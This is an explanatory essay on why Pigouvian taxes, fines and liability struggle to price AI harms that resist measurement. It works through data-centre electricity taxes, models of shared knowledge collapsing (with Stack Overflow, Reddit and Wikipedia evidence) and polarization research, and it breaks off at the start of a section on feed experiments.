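# AI harms that taxes, fines and liability cannot reach because they resist measurement

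## What taxes, fines and liability must be able to count

When a business harms people who have no dealings with it, governments usually either tax the harmful activity, as many do with carbon emissions, or let the victims sue for their losses. Legislators and scholars have proposed both for artificial intelligence. Both turn harm into a sum of money, so someone must be able to estimate how large the harm is and identify who caused it. That is hard but possible for a burst dam. It may be impossible for some of the effects researchers suspect AI has, which include degrading a society's shared knowledge, making political camps more hostile and weakening abilities that people have handed over to software. It is still unclear how much of this is happening, how much of it AI causes and what it costs.

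### A tax equal to the harm

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in the price. Factory smoke is the standard example, because the neighbours who breathe it have no part in setting the price of the factory's goods. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) recounts how the economist Arthur Pigou used this example in 1920 to argue that a tax could add the missing cost to the price.

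An internality is a cost that people impose on themselves by misjudging their own interest, as a smoker does who later wishes he had never started. Industrial democracies already accept "sin taxes" on goods that damage their users' health (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*). Internalities often occur together with externalities, which are costs imposed on others. Acemoglu and Johnson cite research suggesting that many active users of social media would prefer the product not to exist, but stay on it for fear of missing out. By staying, each user bears a cost and makes it harder for everyone else to leave.

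Suppose a firm runs a diesel generator. The first hour in a month is worth about $100 to it and each further hour is worth $2 less than the one before, so that by the fiftieth hour the benefit has fallen to nothing. Every hour also does $30 of damage to the neighbours' health. Left alone, the firm runs the generator for 50 hours. The last 15 of those hours are worth less than $30 each to the firm, so they do more damage than good. A tax of $30 an hour makes the firm stop at 35. The neighbours escape $450 of damage, the firm gives up $225 of benefit, and society as a whole is $225 better off. (The tax revenue moves money from the firm to the state, so it cancels out of the sum.)

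After q hours, the benefit of one more hour is a − bq, where b is the rate at which the benefit falls. In this example, a is 100 and b is 2. The marginal external damage, d, is the monetary value of the harm that one more hour of the activity does to others. A firm that faces a tax of t per hour stops where a − bq = t, while the best stopping point for society is where a − bq = d. These points coincide when t = d, which is the Pigouvian rule. A tax that follows this rule is a Pigouvian tax.

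The rule is attractive because the government needs to know only one number, d, to apply it. The tax office doesn't have to know what the generator is for, what else the firm could do or how many hours would be best, because the firm works that out for itself once it faces the right price.

### Liability as a price

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, can produce the same incentive without a tax office. Its simplest form is strict liability, under which an injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, models an injurer who spends x on care and then causes an accident with probability p(x), which does harm h. Society wants to minimize the total expected cost, x + p(x)h. Under strict liability the injurer pays for both its care and any harm, so its own expected cost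 is also x + p(x)h, and the level of care that minimizes its cost also minimizes society's.

Take a haulage firm that moves chemicals by tanker, where a spill does $100,000 of harm.

| Spending on care per trip | Chance of a spill | Firm's expected cost if it pays $100,000 per spill | Firm's expected cost if it pays $1 million per spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| $3,000 | 4% | $7,000 | $43,000 |
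| $6,000 | 2% | $8,000 | $26,000 |

When the firm pays exactly the harm it causes, it spends the right amount on care, $3,000 a trip. It also makes the right number of trips, because each one costs it the full $7,000 that it costs society. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if its care fell below a standard that the courts set. A firm that meets a $3,000 standard pays nothing for the spills that still happen, so it will make a trip worth $5,000 to it even though the trip costs society $7,000. Shavell proved that either rule can bring about the right level of care, but that negligence leads to too much of the activity.

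If the firm takes the right level of care, it expects to pay $4,000 a trip in damages. A tax of $4,000 a trip would have the same effect on how many trips it makes, but to reward care as well, the tax would have to fall as the firm's spills became less likely. The firm would pay the tax in advance, based on expected harm, whereas it pays damages afterwards, based on actual harm. Over many trips the totals are equal, provided that expected payments equal expected harm.

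Expected payments often fall short of the harm because some injurers escape liability. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the textbook correction: if an injurer pays in only a fraction q of cases, courts should award h/q, where h is the harm. If victims can trace one in four $100,000 spills, the haulier should pay $400,000 for each traced spill, which brings his expected payment per spill back to $100,000. The correction works when q is known and moderate. If victims can trace only one spill in a thousand, the formula requires an award of $100 million for a $100,000 spill, which few hauliers could pay.

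### Fines that price and fines that punish

Under strict liability, damages have to match the harm for a firm to take the right amount of care. In the last column of the table, the firm must pay $1 million for a $100,000 spill, so its cheapest choice is to spend $6,000 on care, twice what the risk justifies.

When a rule punishes only breach, the penalty does not have to equal the harm. Suppose the law requires a firm to spend $3,000 on care and makes it pay $1 million for a spill only if it spent less. The firm spends $3,000 and stops there, since more care would save it nothing. It would make the same choice if the payment were $2 million. Shavell makes this point about negligence, and it also applies to fines that regulators impose without waiting for an accident. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, any fine above $30,000 makes it cheaper to comply than to skip the $3,000 of care.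 Regulators can calculate that threshold from the cost of compliance and the chance of getting caught, without measuring the harm from a spill.

The word "fine" covers both prices and penalties, and only prices need a damage figure. A charge per tonne spilled is a price, and the firm may keep spilling if it finds the price worth paying. A fine for driving without the required valve is a penalty, which nobody is meant to find worth paying. Faivre and Cen record the complaint that firms may treat a tax as a fee for carrying on. This is a fault if the tax was meant to stop the conduct; otherwise, it is what Pigou intended.

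Penalties also have drawbacks. Shavell notes that when courts or inspectors make mistakes about who broke the rule, very large penalties lead firms to take excessive care to protect themselves against those mistakes. Someone also had to decide that $3,000 was the right amount to demand, which took at least a rough idea of how spills happen and how bad they are. With a penalty, this guesswork happens when the rule is written rather than when the firm is charged, and it can be cruder.

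### Five measurement requirements

Calculating d requires five things: a baseline, a unit, a source, a money value, and a harm that becomes visible while the payer can still be charged. A harm is hard to measure if at least one of these cannot be obtained at reasonable cost. The definition includes cost because researchers with a large enough budget could measure many things that no tax office or court will ever measure routinely.

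Harm is the difference between what happened and a baseline, which is what would have happened otherwise. If a firm pollutes a district, some residents would have developed cancer anyway, and the firm is legally liable only for the cancers it caused. Epidemiologists can estimate the baseline number of cancers from similar districts without the pollution. They can't do this when an exposure reaches nearly everyone within a few years, as has roughly happened with chatbots, or when nobody took measurements beforehand. Faivre and Cen note that job displacement by AI is hard to distinguish from ordinary productivity growth.

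A tax needs a countable unit that rises and falls with the harm. Tonnes of carbon dioxide work well because each tonne causes about the same amount of warming. With AI, words generated, queries answered and accounts opened can all be counted, but the harm may not rise with the count. A chatbot can produce a million words of harmless recipes and then one paragraph of dangerous medical advice, and a tax per word would fall almost entirely on the recipes.

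The harm must also have an identifiable source, because someone has to pay. Misinformation clearly fails this requirement, since a reader's false belief may come partly from a model, a website that reprinted its output, a platform that spread it and a relative who passed it on. This is a bigger problem for lawsuits than for taxes. A plaintiff has to connect a particular defendant to a particular loss, while a carbon tax requires a record of who emitted each tonne but not proof of which emissions caused which flood.

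The fourth requirement is that the harm has a money value. A court can look up the price of a wrecked lorry in a catalogue, but trust in a newspaper and the ability to read a map have no listed price. Economists do have ways to infer such values from surveys and from what people pay for related things. Faivre and Cen doubt that some harms, including privacy loss and discrimination, should be priced even in principle, because a price suggests that a certain amount of violation is acceptable once someone has paid for it.

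A claim that passes every other test can still fail because the harm appears too late. By the time a disease appears thirty years after exposure, the company may have dissolved, the records may be gone and the legal deadline may have passed. A company that is still trading may owe more than it owns. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem, and Shavell observes that such a company takes too little care from the start because it will never pay the full damages. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms he described were imminent or substantial, but said they might be hard or impossible to reverse by the time they had fully arrived. A government can impose a tax before the harm occurs, but it then has to base the rate on a forecast.

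### Data centres, where the meter mostly works

AI's resource use comes close to passing all five tests. The data centres that house AI servers draw electricity and often water, and utilities have metered both for a century. The use is measured in kilowatt-hours or gallons, the source is the account holder, and the reading arrives every month, while the customer is still in business.

Ireland uses ordinary meter readings to measure how much electricity its data centres use. According to its Central Statistics Office, they used 7,663 gigawatt-hours in 2025, or 23 percent of all metered electricity in the country, up from 5 percent in 2015. But the source data have no category for data centres, so the statisticians identify them by searching for operators' names, reading industry reports and checking what business the heaviest electricity users are in.

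Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, introduced a tax on their metered electricity use. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to the end of June 2028. Utilities add the tax to the bill as a separate line. Operators must also report and pay tax on power they generate themselves, which closes the most obvious way to avoid it. Wingfield (2026), in *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*, calls it the first tax of its kind.

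Virginia's tax on data-centre electricity is measurable but hardly Pigouvian. The rate came out of a budget dispute over whether to end a sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment. Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax* describes a compromise that kept the exemption and added the new charge. The state also keeps no more than $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what each paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the industry reaches that ceiling at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. Beyond it, an operator who uses more electricity still pays a larger share of the total, but the industry's total payment barely changes, even though the damage continues to increase with use.

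The Virginia law does not separate AI from a data centre's other work, such as storing photographs and running payrolls. Lawmakers were probably wise not to try. De Vries-Gao (2025), in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, found that operators' environmental reports do not distinguish AI workloads from others, so he could only approximate AI's share from general figures. He estimates AI's carbon emissions in 2025 at 32.6 to 79.7 million tons, a nearly 2.5-fold range. VU Amsterdam's *AI's hidden carbon and water footprint* (2025) estimates that AI used 15 to 20 percent of global data-centre electricity in 2024.

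Narrower units, such as the chatbot query, are a worse basis for a tax than the kilowatt-hour. *Information is Power* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports estimates of the energy in one query that range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that energy per AI task has lately fallen at least tenfold each year, while newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply. A tax per query would soon be out of date, a problem that a tax per kilowatt-hour avoids.

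The US Energy Information Administration is trying to fill the gap. In March 2026 it began voluntary pilot studies, for which it identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia area (EIA, 2026). In a letter published by Senator Warren's office, senators asked the agency to collect the energy use of AI servers separately from that of general cloud computing. On November 27 the agency proposed an annual survey of every data centre of one megawatt or more, which would cover about 1,400 filers according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

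For a tax on damage, however, distinguishing AI from other computing hardly matters. A kilowatt-hour from a gas plant does the same harm whether it is used to train a model or store photos. Governments need to distinguish them only if they want to tax AI itself, either to raise revenue or to slow it down.

Water use is harder to tax accurately. A gallon drawn in a dry county does more harm than one drawn beside a large river, so a uniform rate will be wrong nearly everywhere. Much of the water is also used by power stations to generate the data centre's electricity, so the site's own meter doesn't record it. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) found that among the large technology companies only Meta discloses this indirect use, which typically far exceeds what a site consumes for cooling. Companies are also replacing water-intensive cooling with systems that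 need more electricity. A tax based only on the site's water meter would encourage this switch, and power stations would offset some of the saving by using more water.

### How wrong a tax rate can be

Nobody in Virginia showed that a kilowatt-hour does 1.1 cents of harm. People often argue that if a government cannot measure the damage, it cannot set the rate of a corrective tax and so should not impose one. The generator example gives a way to check this argument.

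With a tax of t, the firm runs the generator for (a − t)/b hours, when the right number is (a − d)/b, so it is off by |t − d|/b hours. The gap between an hour's benefit and its damage grows steadily from zero at the right number of hours to |t − d| at the number the firm chooses. The total loss is therefore the area of a triangle, (t − d)²/(2b). With no tax, t = 0 and the loss is d²/(2b).

| Tax per hour | Hours run | Loss compared with the best outcome |
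|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50 | $225 |
| $15 | 42.5 | $56.25 |
| $30 (correct) | 35 | $0 |
| $45 | 27.5 | $56.25 |
| $60 | 20 | $225 |
| $80 | 10 | $625 |

A tax set 50% too high or too low still removes three quarters of the loss, and any rate above zero and below twice the best rate is better than no tax. This assumes that the benefit of each additional hour falls in a straight line and that every hour does equal damage. If damage per hour instead rises in a straight line, the losses with and without the tax grow by the same factor, so the range of rates that are better than no tax stays the same. The gain must also cover the cost of collecting the tax, which is one more reason to prefer a meter that already exists.

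By this test, Virginia's tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour is better than no tax if each kilowatt-hour causes more than 0.55 cents of harm that nothing else already charges for. A gas-fired power station emits roughly 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so valuing that carbon dioxide at about $14 a tonne would be enough to reach the threshold without counting any other harm. The tax may well be better than none, even if legislators were only looking for revenue.

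Even very wide uncertainty about d is no argument against the tax, so long as the average estimate is well above zero. Suppose the government's estimates of d have mean m and variance v, and it sets the tax at m. The expected loss is v/(2b) with the tax and (m² + v)/(2b) without it. The expected gain from taxing is therefore m²/(2b), whatever the variance.

A much more serious objection is that the average may not be well above zero. If the activity is as likely to help other people as to harm them, m is close to zero and so is the gain. If it in fact helps them, a tax makes matters worse. If each hour of the generator brings the neighbours a $10 benefit, d is −10 and the best policy is a subsidy. Doing nothing then loses $25, and the $30 tax loses $400.

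Even for data centres, it can be unclear whether an effect is a harm or a benefit. Residents near them complain of rising electricity bills, but the IEA finds that the effect depends on the system. A large new customer can force expensive investment and raise everyone's prices where supply is tight, but if there is spare capacity, a steady new customer can lower prices by spreading the fixed costs over more sales. A regulator who knows the local grid can tell which case applies. For a suspected harm such as polarization, there may be no comparable way to tell the direction of the effect.

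The calculation also assumes that the tax falls on the thing that does the damage. If it falls on something unrelated, the damage per taxed unit is zero, and the formula gives a loss of t²/(2b) with no benefit to offset it. A $30 tax on the hours of a clean generator costs $225 a month in lost benefit and does not reduce smoke. The number of words a chatbot produces may likewise have little to do with the harm it causes. Refining the tax rate does not help, because the government is counting the wrong thing.

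Many of AI's benefits are also unmeasured. The IEA notes that no comprehensive statistics exist even on how often and how deeply people use AI. A tax can work without measuring benefits to users, who weigh those benefits themselves when they face a higher price, but it has to account for benefits to third parties because d is the net effect on others. For example, a student who learns something from a chatbot and teaches it to a friend creates a positive externality. Suppose that an hour of some activity does $30 of harm to outsiders and $20 of good, and that the regulator measures only the harm. The right tax is $10, but the regulator charges $30, which is more than twice the net damage. With the same slope as before, the loss is $100, compared with $25 if the activity were left untaxed.

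## Weakened shared knowledge

When a programmer works out why a software update crashes her website and posts the fix on a public forum, thousands of strangers can use it without paying her, so the post is a positive externality. If a chatbot repairs the site instead, she gets it working sooner but posts nothing. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens when a whole society turns to AI in this way. The loss it describes is separate from any decline in the programmer's own ability, because the public would lose the post even if she kept all her skills.

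### How private study feeds a public stock

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, everyone needs two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge applies to everyone, such as how a disease responds to a drug. Context-specific knowledge concerns a person's own case, such as what is wrong with a particular patient. They assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. For example, a doctor who observes the symptoms but doesn't understand the disease cannot treat it.

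In each period, a new group of people decides how hard to study. Effort e lowers a person's payoff by e^α/α, where α > 1 sets how steeply this loss rises with effort. Studying gives each person a better answer about their own case. It also adds a little information about the general question to a public record that later groups inherit. Each person's addition is so small that people ignore it and study only to improve their own answer.

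If an AI agent gives each person a recommendation about their own case, further study is worth less to them, so they do less of it. Each person is better off at that moment, but they add less to the shared record.

The model measures the stock of general knowledge by its precision, X, which is one divided by the variance of the best public estimate. The stock changes according to this rule:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λE) + Σ²

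Here E is the group's total effort, λ is the public information that each unit of effort yields, and Σ² is the rate at which knowledge goes out of date as new diseases appear and software changes. New contributions add λE to the stock, and then changes in the world make everyone a little less certain.

The stock is steady when X(t+1) equals X(t), which rearranges to X(X + λE) = λE/Σ². If Σ² is 0.1 and λE is 1, then X(X + 1) = 10 and X is about 2.70. The model counts an answer as right if it falls within one unit of the truth, and at this stock people get the general question right about 90% of the time. If AI advice cuts λE to 0.25 and effort stays at that level, the steady stock falls to about 1.46 and people are right about 77% of the time. The stock falls gradually, to 2.28 after one period, 1.66 after five and 1.50 after ten.

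Cutting contributions by three-quarters removes a little under half of the stock of shared knowledge. Change in the world erodes a small stock by only about Σ²X² each period, so half the stock needs roughly a quarter of the upkeep. The stock would collapse only if something else outweighed this effect.

### When decline becomes collapse

Effort would fall below 0.25. A good answer about one's own case is useful only alongside general knowledge, so the return to study falls as X falls. In the example, the chance of getting the general question right drops from 90% to 77%, which reduces the return to study by the same proportion, about 14%.

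People then reduce their effort by an amount that depends on α. The elasticity of effort, meaning the percentage change in effort for each 1% change in its return, is at most 1/(α − 1). A 14% lower return therefore cuts effort by up to 26% if α is 1.5, and by up to 53% if α is 1.2. The lower effort reduces the stock again, which reduces the return again.

Whether this spiral stops depends on how fast effort falls compared with the upkeep the stock needs. When the stock is already small, halving it multiplies the return to study by about 0.71 and cuts the upkeep to a quarter. If α − 1 is exactly 1/4, effort is proportional to the fourth power of the return, so it also falls to a quarter. If α − 1 is below 1/4, effort falls faster than upkeep and a small stock dwindles to nothing. If it is above 1/4, effort falls more slowly than upkeep and a small stock grows back.

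In the collapse-prone case, when the AI's accuracy is below a certain threshold, society's stock of knowledge settles at a high level if it starts above a tipping point and falls to zero if it starts below. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Above the accuracy threshold, no positive stock can sustain itself, so a small improvement that takes the AI past the threshold reduces the long-run stock from well above zero to zero.

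An elasticity above four means that effort responds very strongly. The paper is purely theoretical and does not estimate this elasticity for any real group of people. Acemoglu and colleagues expect effort to be less elastic in fields such as medicine, where training is compulsory. An elasticity above four seems more likely in a forum where participation is voluntary. When α − 1 is above 1/4, better AI advice still lowers the steady stock of knowledge, but a small stock no longer shrinks to nothing by itself.

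### Why better advice can leave people worse off

In the strictest version of the model, a decision succeeds only if the person is right about the general question and the AI is right about that person's own case. If people are right 77% of the time and the AI 90% of the time, about 70% of decisions succeed. Perfect advice would raise that to 77% if people's general knowledge stayed the same. But if people studied less as a result and got the general question right only 60% of the time, the success rate would fall to 60%.

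They would also have saved some effort, which is a benefit in the model. But as advice gets closer to perfect accuracy, each further improvement helps less and each further loss of general knowledge does more harm. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that, under a mild technical condition, long-run welfare therefore falls once accuracy passes a certain level.

### A moratorium, a cap and better pooling

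In the model, the remedy for a society near the tipping point is to first suppress all personalised AI advice, so that people go back to studying and the stock of knowledge recovers. The regulator then allows the advice back, but adds enough random error to hold its accuracy at the level that maximises long-run welfare. The moratorium is unnecessary if the stock is already large enough, and it fails if the stock has fallen so far that knowledge would keep shrinking even without AI.

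The case for a moratorium is weaker than it looks, because the calculation ranks policies by average welfare over an infinite future. A finite transition does not affect that average, so a fifty-year ban would not lower it, even though people would go without good medical advice for those fifty years.

Setting the cap requires information that nobody has. When a society pools knowledge very well, the best accuracy approaches 1/α of the accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable. In the collapse-prone case α is below 1.25, so the regulator would be aiming less than a fifth below a threshold it would have to guess.

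Better pooling, which means that each person's discoveries reach more people, is the most attractive of the three. In the model, it always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives public forums, professional networks, open repositories and internet search as examples. A government can improve these without knowing α or the threshold. The protection is limited, though, because the accuracy a society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of its pooling capacity, so each tenfold improvement in pooling raises tolerable accuracy by roughly the same amount.

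### The fall of Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, is the clearest case of people contributing less to a shared record. The annual counts below come from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the busiest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
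| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Users asked 969 questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). The share of developers in the site's annual survey who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *A look back before we look forward*, 2026).

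AI did not start the decline, since the number of questions asked each year had already fallen by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and newcomers had long complained of hostile moderation. Poleg, in *Questions Humans Still Ask*, adds that AI cannot be blamed for all of the decline since then, because moderators went on strike in 2023 and the site changed its rules on AI content. But questions fell by a further 92% in the three years after 2022, and it is hard to see what other than AI could have caused most of that drop.

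*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of questions asked about 30 programming languages with the trend before ChatGPT. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, the number was about 80% below that trend. The drop tended to be largest for languages that already had the most questions, and so the most text for AI models to learn from.

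Han and colleagues also used an AI model, checked against human ratings, to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about Python. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. If Python's volume also fell by 80%, the number of basic questions dropped by about 96% and the number of advanced questions by a little under 30%. The loss of knowledge is much smaller than the drop in total questions suggests, because the site already holds some 24 million questions and many of the missing basic ones would have been near-duplicates.

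The company makes a similar defence. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that the company's head of community said critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for a loss of knowledge. This is fair for the archive but less convincing for software created after volunteers wrote it. In the model, the inflow of new knowledge keeps the stock from going out of date.

### Reddit and Wikipedia held up better

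Studies of online help communities in the first months after ChatGPT's release gave very different estimates of how much activity fell. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) collects these estimates. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found a 25% fall in Stack Overflow activity relative to other websites. Xue and colleagues found an average fall of 14%, but had reported 2.6% in an earlier version of the same study. Gao and Hahn found a fall of about 8% in Reddit advice communities.

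Ibrahim and Zaki suspected that some of these figures reflected older trends. They compared 26 Reddit communities that give factual advice, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities where a chatbot is a poor substitute. In their main test, they compared the six months after ChatGPT's launch with the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the 95% confidence interval excludes any fall larger than 3.4%.

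They then repeated the comparison at 66 earlier dates, before ChatGPT could have had any effect. Communities for idle curiosity, such as the one where people ask for simple explanations, appeared to lose 18% of their posts after the launch, but they had already been losing about 18% a year for at least five years. A researcher without that history could easily have published the figure as an effect of AI.

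This is good evidence against a general retreat from asking people for help, but six months is early. The advice communities had 24% more posts in 2024–25 than in 2021–22. By then Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and begun putting AI summaries above its search results, so Ibrahim and Zaki do not attribute the rise to ChatGPT.

The evidence that Wikipedia has lost readers to ChatGPT is stronger than the evidence that it has lost editors. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius et al., 2025) compares popular, recently created articles that ChatGPT's underlying model could imitate well with those it could not, based on versions the model wrote itself. After ChatGPT launched, the well-imitated articles lost views relative to the others. The evidence on edits was only suggestive. Among the newest articles, the gap in editing opened mainly because activity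 on the hard-to-imitate ones rose, which is consistent with substitution but does not show editors abandoning Wikipedia.

*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) examines almost 25 years of edits to the English Wikipedia. It reports short-term changes after ChatGPT's release but little evidence that ChatGPT altered the long-run trends in how people edit, discuss and govern the site.

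In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views on Wikipedia were down roughly 8% from the same months of 2024, according to the Pew Research Center. According to a University of Washington paper, Google's AI summaries caused a fall of about 5% in visits to Wikipedia from search engines, though Google disputes the measure (Southern, 2026, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*).

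Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer editors, since many editors begin as readers who notice a mistake. Henner (2026) reports in *Wikipedia at 25* that new registrations across Wikimedia's projects fell by 36% between 2016 and 2025, while edits rose by 37%. Henner, who once chaired the Wikimedia Foundation's board, doubts that AI is the main cause and thinks younger people have moved away from reading articles altogether.

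### Uniform writing and false text

The quality of contributions matters as well as their number. Pooling guesses works because different people make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. Averaging 100 people's independent guesses cuts the variance of the error by a factor of 100. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they all consulted the same chatbot, the result is only as good as the average of about nine independent guesses.

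Some evidence suggests that AI makes people's writing more alike. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which essays written with ChatGPT resembled one another much more than essays written without it. But similar essays do not necessarily contain the same errors, and only shared errors would damage the pooled estimate in this way.

False statements generated by AI take up people's time even when somebody catches them. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект загрожує Вікіпедії* (2026), relaying a report in The Guardian, describes Wikipedia editors spending their time checking large amounts of AI-written text that may contain errors. Reeves and colleagues record that English Wikipedia decided in March 2026 to block such text. No one has measured how much of contributors' effort goes into checking, but if it took up half of all their effort in the earlier example,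 λE would fall from 1 to 0.5 and the steady stock from 2.70 to 2.0.

The volume of machine text looks modest, at least on Reddit. Ibrahim and Zaki ran AI-text detectors on 274,411 posts and found that the machine-written share had grown by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones. They could not estimate the total share. They found no extra growth in comments, but their detectors were poor at recognizing comments written by some newer models.

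### Who else produces general knowledge

Everyone in the model belongs to a single generation, has the same motives and studies only to get an answer for their own use. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that not everyone in real societies behaves this way. She draws on the anthropological idea that grandmothers, who are past childbearing age, devote their effort to passing on what they know. Senior doctors, engineers and teachers do something similar at work. Better AI advice does not remove their reason for contributing, because they do it to teach others.

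The equation supports her argument. If everyone else stops contributing and these dedicated contributors supply an inflow of 0.05, a twentieth of the original, the steady stock is about 0.68, a quarter of the original 2.70. People still get the general question right 59% of the time. A small stock needs so little upkeep that a few dedicated contributors are enough to prevent a collapse to zero.

A large decline is still possible. If beginners now hand to AI the work through which experts once learned, there may be fewer experts a generation later. Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, thinks the model is too optimistic for another reason. It leaves out markets, which in his view already reward personalised prediction and underpay the people who check and replicate claims.

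AI can also add to general knowledge directly. Acemoglu and colleagues modeled this in an extension where machines supply a constant inflow, which has the same effect as Robbins's experts. The stock of general knowledge never reaches zero, and it rises with the machines' contribution, but more accurate personal advice still lowers it. In another extension, better AI also improves pooling. Their main result still holds if pooling improves slowly enough as accuracy rises, but they did not show that it holds otherwise.

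Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to contribute most to general knowledge in fields where a computer can check the result. Their examples include a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, a search that found faster ways to multiply matrices, and systems that write mathematical proofs for other software to verify. AI seems unlikely to cause a collapse of general knowledge in fields like these.

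Where checking is slow or expensive, AI-generated material may repeat existing knowledge more often than it adds to it. People still learn that a new drug causes headaches in elderly patients, or that a software library fails on an old phone, mostly because somebody runs into the problem and tells others.

### Shared knowledge against the five requirements

Even with excellent records, it is hard to establish what would have happened without AI. Stack Overflow has counted its questions since 2008, yet estimates of ChatGPT's early effect there range from 2.6% to 25%. Researchers struggle to find a comparable community unaffected by AI, and participation was already changing before ChatGPT arrived. The question counts also vary. For December 2025, PPC Land's query returned 3,314 questions and KIberblick's returned 4,166.

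Shared knowledge, X in the equation, cannot be measured directly. Questions, edits and page views can be counted, but the Python figures show that a count of questions can be very misleading when most of the missing ones were easy. Counting AI queries is no better. The public loses a write-up when a chatbot solves a new problem that the user would otherwise have written up, but the provider's records look much the same as when the chatbot repeats an answer that has been in the archive since 2012, which costs the public nothing.

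The source of the harm is even harder to establish, because the harm consists of things people did not do. A plaintiff would have to show that a particular stranger would have posted a specific answer if a particular company's chatbot had not helped her first. A tax could avoid this by charging every provider according to use, but it would then face the problem with the unit.

There is also no market price for what the public has lost, because contributors gave their work away. Technology companies pay for access to such material, and PPC Land reports that Reddit's data licensing brought in $36 million in one quarter. But these payments are for existing posts, so they don't measure the value of answers that nobody wrote or of the better decisions people would have made with them.

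The timing is the least certain of the five. In the worked example, more than half of the eventual loss arrives within two periods, but a period in the model is one generation of learners, which could be a few years in software or several decades in medicine. The AI companies may well still be in business when the damage shows. But if the collapse-prone case is the real one, the stock of shared knowledge may by then have fallen too low to recover, and no payment from the companies would restore it without a new source of knowledge.

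## Polarization and mass persuasion

Political hostility can't be counted the way Stack Overflow's missing questions can, so researchers mostly ask people how they feel about each other. AI could affect those feelings through the ranking algorithms that decide which posts people see on social media, and through chatbots, which occasionally talk to people about politics. Experiments on feeds mostly measure hostility between parties, while experiments on chatbots mostly measure whether people change their minds, which can happen without any change in hostility.

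### What a thermometer degree measures

Affective polarization is dislike of people in the opposing political camp. Surveys measure it by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The gap is a person's rating of their own party minus their rating of the other party. In the United States, the average gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

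Other measures concern issues. Attitude polarization is how extreme people's own policy positions are, and perceived issue polarization is how far people believe their positions are from those of a party's members. Whether two people agree on policy does not determine whether they like each other.

A degree on the feeling thermometer has no fixed meaning, unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide. The woman's gap of 60 shrinks to 55 whether she warms to her opponents by five degrees or cools toward her own side by five. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found both patterns among Americans who had short conversations with partisan chatbots. When a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, polarization fell mainly because they cooled toward that party. When a chatbot from the other party agreed with them, polarization fell mainly because they warmed to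 the other party.

No accepted rate converts degrees on the feeling thermometer into outcomes people would pay to avoid, such as political violence or a legislature that cannot pass a budget. Researchers often convert degrees into the number of years polarization would take to rise that much at its long-run rate. This makes a small effect easier to picture, but it only compares one thermometer reading with another, and the monetary cost of a year's rise is also unknown.

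### Experiments on feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of consenting users. In one experiment they replaced the ranking algorithm with a chronological feed. In others they removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources. The chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but none of the three feed changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

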